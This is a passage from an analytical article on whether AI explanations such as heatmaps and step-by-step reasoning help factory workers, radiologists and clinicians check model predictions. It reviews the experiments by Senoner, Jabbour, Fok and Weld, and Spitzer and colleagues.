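| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Average time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones, without taking longer. Of these workers, 73% also beat the model, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

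The radiologists' balanced accuracy also rose with heatmaps, because they followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their results imply that they wrongly reported lesions in about 32% of the healthy X-rays with the score alone and 23% with heatmaps. The model wrongly flagged only 7%, so following it more often helped on average. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to people following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. Both parts are true of the factory workers, but only the first is true of the radiologists.

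The figures for overruling the model come from very few images. The model's published rates imply that it found 26 of the 28 defective boards and passed 169 of the 172 good ones, making five mistakes. On the X-rays, it found five of the seven with lesions and cleared 40 of the 43 without, again making five mistakes. Many people judged each image, but five other mistakes might have been much easier or harder to spot.

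Senoner and colleagues suggest that Jabbour's heatmaps had a smaller benefit because participants saw biased explanations as well as real ones and may have lost trust in the AI. That could explain the small gain with the standard model, but it would make the result for the biased model more worrying, because suspicious clinicians should have been better at rejecting its predictions.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

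The circuit boards were easier to check mainly because defects are visible. If the heatmap highlights a spot, the worker can compare it with the reference image to see whether a component is missing. This takes little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7 points for the factory's staff. The researchers say the heatmap contains no more information than the score from the AI's perspective, but the location is new to the worker and saves a search.

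Fok and Weld's argument about verification, which they illustrate with a maze, predicts this. Given only an AI's answer that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check it. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution takes very long but checking one is quick.

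The saving can be put into numbers. Suppose a doctor needs s minutes to diagnose a patient unaided and v minutes to check the AI's answer, the AI is right in a share p of cases, and the check never fails. If she checks every answer and starts again when it is wrong, she spends v + (1 − p)s minutes per patient on average. This is less than s only if

v < p × s

If a doctor takes 6 minutes to make a diagnosis unaided and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking the AI's diagnosis has to take less than 4.8 minutes to save her time. An explanation won't save her any time if she still has to read the whole X-ray and all the laboratory results.

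A reliable way to check a model's answers would also protect a doctor from a bad model. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is 80% accurate alone uses an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can tell when it is right, she accepts those answers and solves the rest herself, and her accuracy becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. The accuracy of Jabbour's clinicians fell from 73% to 64% with the biased model and its heatmaps, so they can't have been reliably checking its answers. A heatmap can't show whether a cloudy area is pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart.

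An explanation may also help people reject a wrong answer without helping them find the right one. If the AI's route crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but there may be another way out. Similarly, a radiologist can dismiss a highlighted spot as a blood vessel, but if the model has missed a lesion, she may have to search the whole image to find it. This may be why radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps than without.

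Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies to see whether people with AI and explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five comparisons where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and knowing that an explanation had helped could easily have influenced their judgment that it allowed verification. The factory experiment is a fairer test because it wasn't one of the comparisons they classified, and its result fits the theory. But it had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the workers with heatmaps did better than people alone.

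Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. If a heatmap points to an empty socket on a circuit board, the board is defective even if the model rejected it for some other reason. Dr Amin could not check the answer itself this way. She was using the explanation to judge whether the model's reasoning was sound, and for that purpose an unfaithful explanation is worse than none.

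Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which the table of Ann, Ben and Carla used. That definition counts following a wrong prediction as a mistake even if nobody could have known it was wrong. They would instead judge whether following the AI was the better choice given what the person knew. By that standard, a clinician who saw only the biased model's prediction may have acted reasonably, since she had little reason to distrust it. Clinicians who also saw the highlighted bones had a reason to distrust it, but they did hardly any better.

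### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Reviews of the clinical research report more positive results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found 34 studies that measured the effect on clinicians' decisions, of which 23 reported an improvement and four reported no significant change. But most of the 34 compared clinicians before and after they had the AI's help, or compared their answers with the AI's. A before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Measured that way, the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' trial would have appeared to add 4.4 points, although the prediction alone added 2.9.

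Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did include a group that saw the diagnosis largely without reasons. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no help. The other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

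| Output from the language model | Its own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who read the step-by-step argument were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (p = 0.040). Some of this advantage probably comes from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in one more case out of 20, which could account for up to about 5 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group was still more accurate. They found no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right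 or all three were wrong, but this excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most.

Radiologists who saw the argument followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis, so there is no sign that the argument exposed errors. It mostly made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. The paper concludes that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but this seems true only in comparison with the list of five. All the groups that received help found it about equally helpful, so a survey would not have shown which format was best.

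The list of five did worst, although it resembles the way doctors are taught to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so people stop considering anything else. The first diagnosis on the list was also wrong in more cases than the other outputs were, and those cases may have been harder.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports more hopeful results for clinicians identifying genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After a wrong prediction, their confidence fell by 0.154 on average if they also saw which areas the model had used, and by 0.056 if they didn't. After a correct prediction, it rose by 0.409 with the explanation and 0.296 without it. Both differences favor the explanation, but the standard errors are large, and the pattern of correct and incorrect answers was similar in the two groups.

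Doctors may find it harder to check explanations at work than in these studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find very reassuring. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had unlimited time for each case but still accepted nearly a third of the wrong diagnoses that came with a step-by-step argument.
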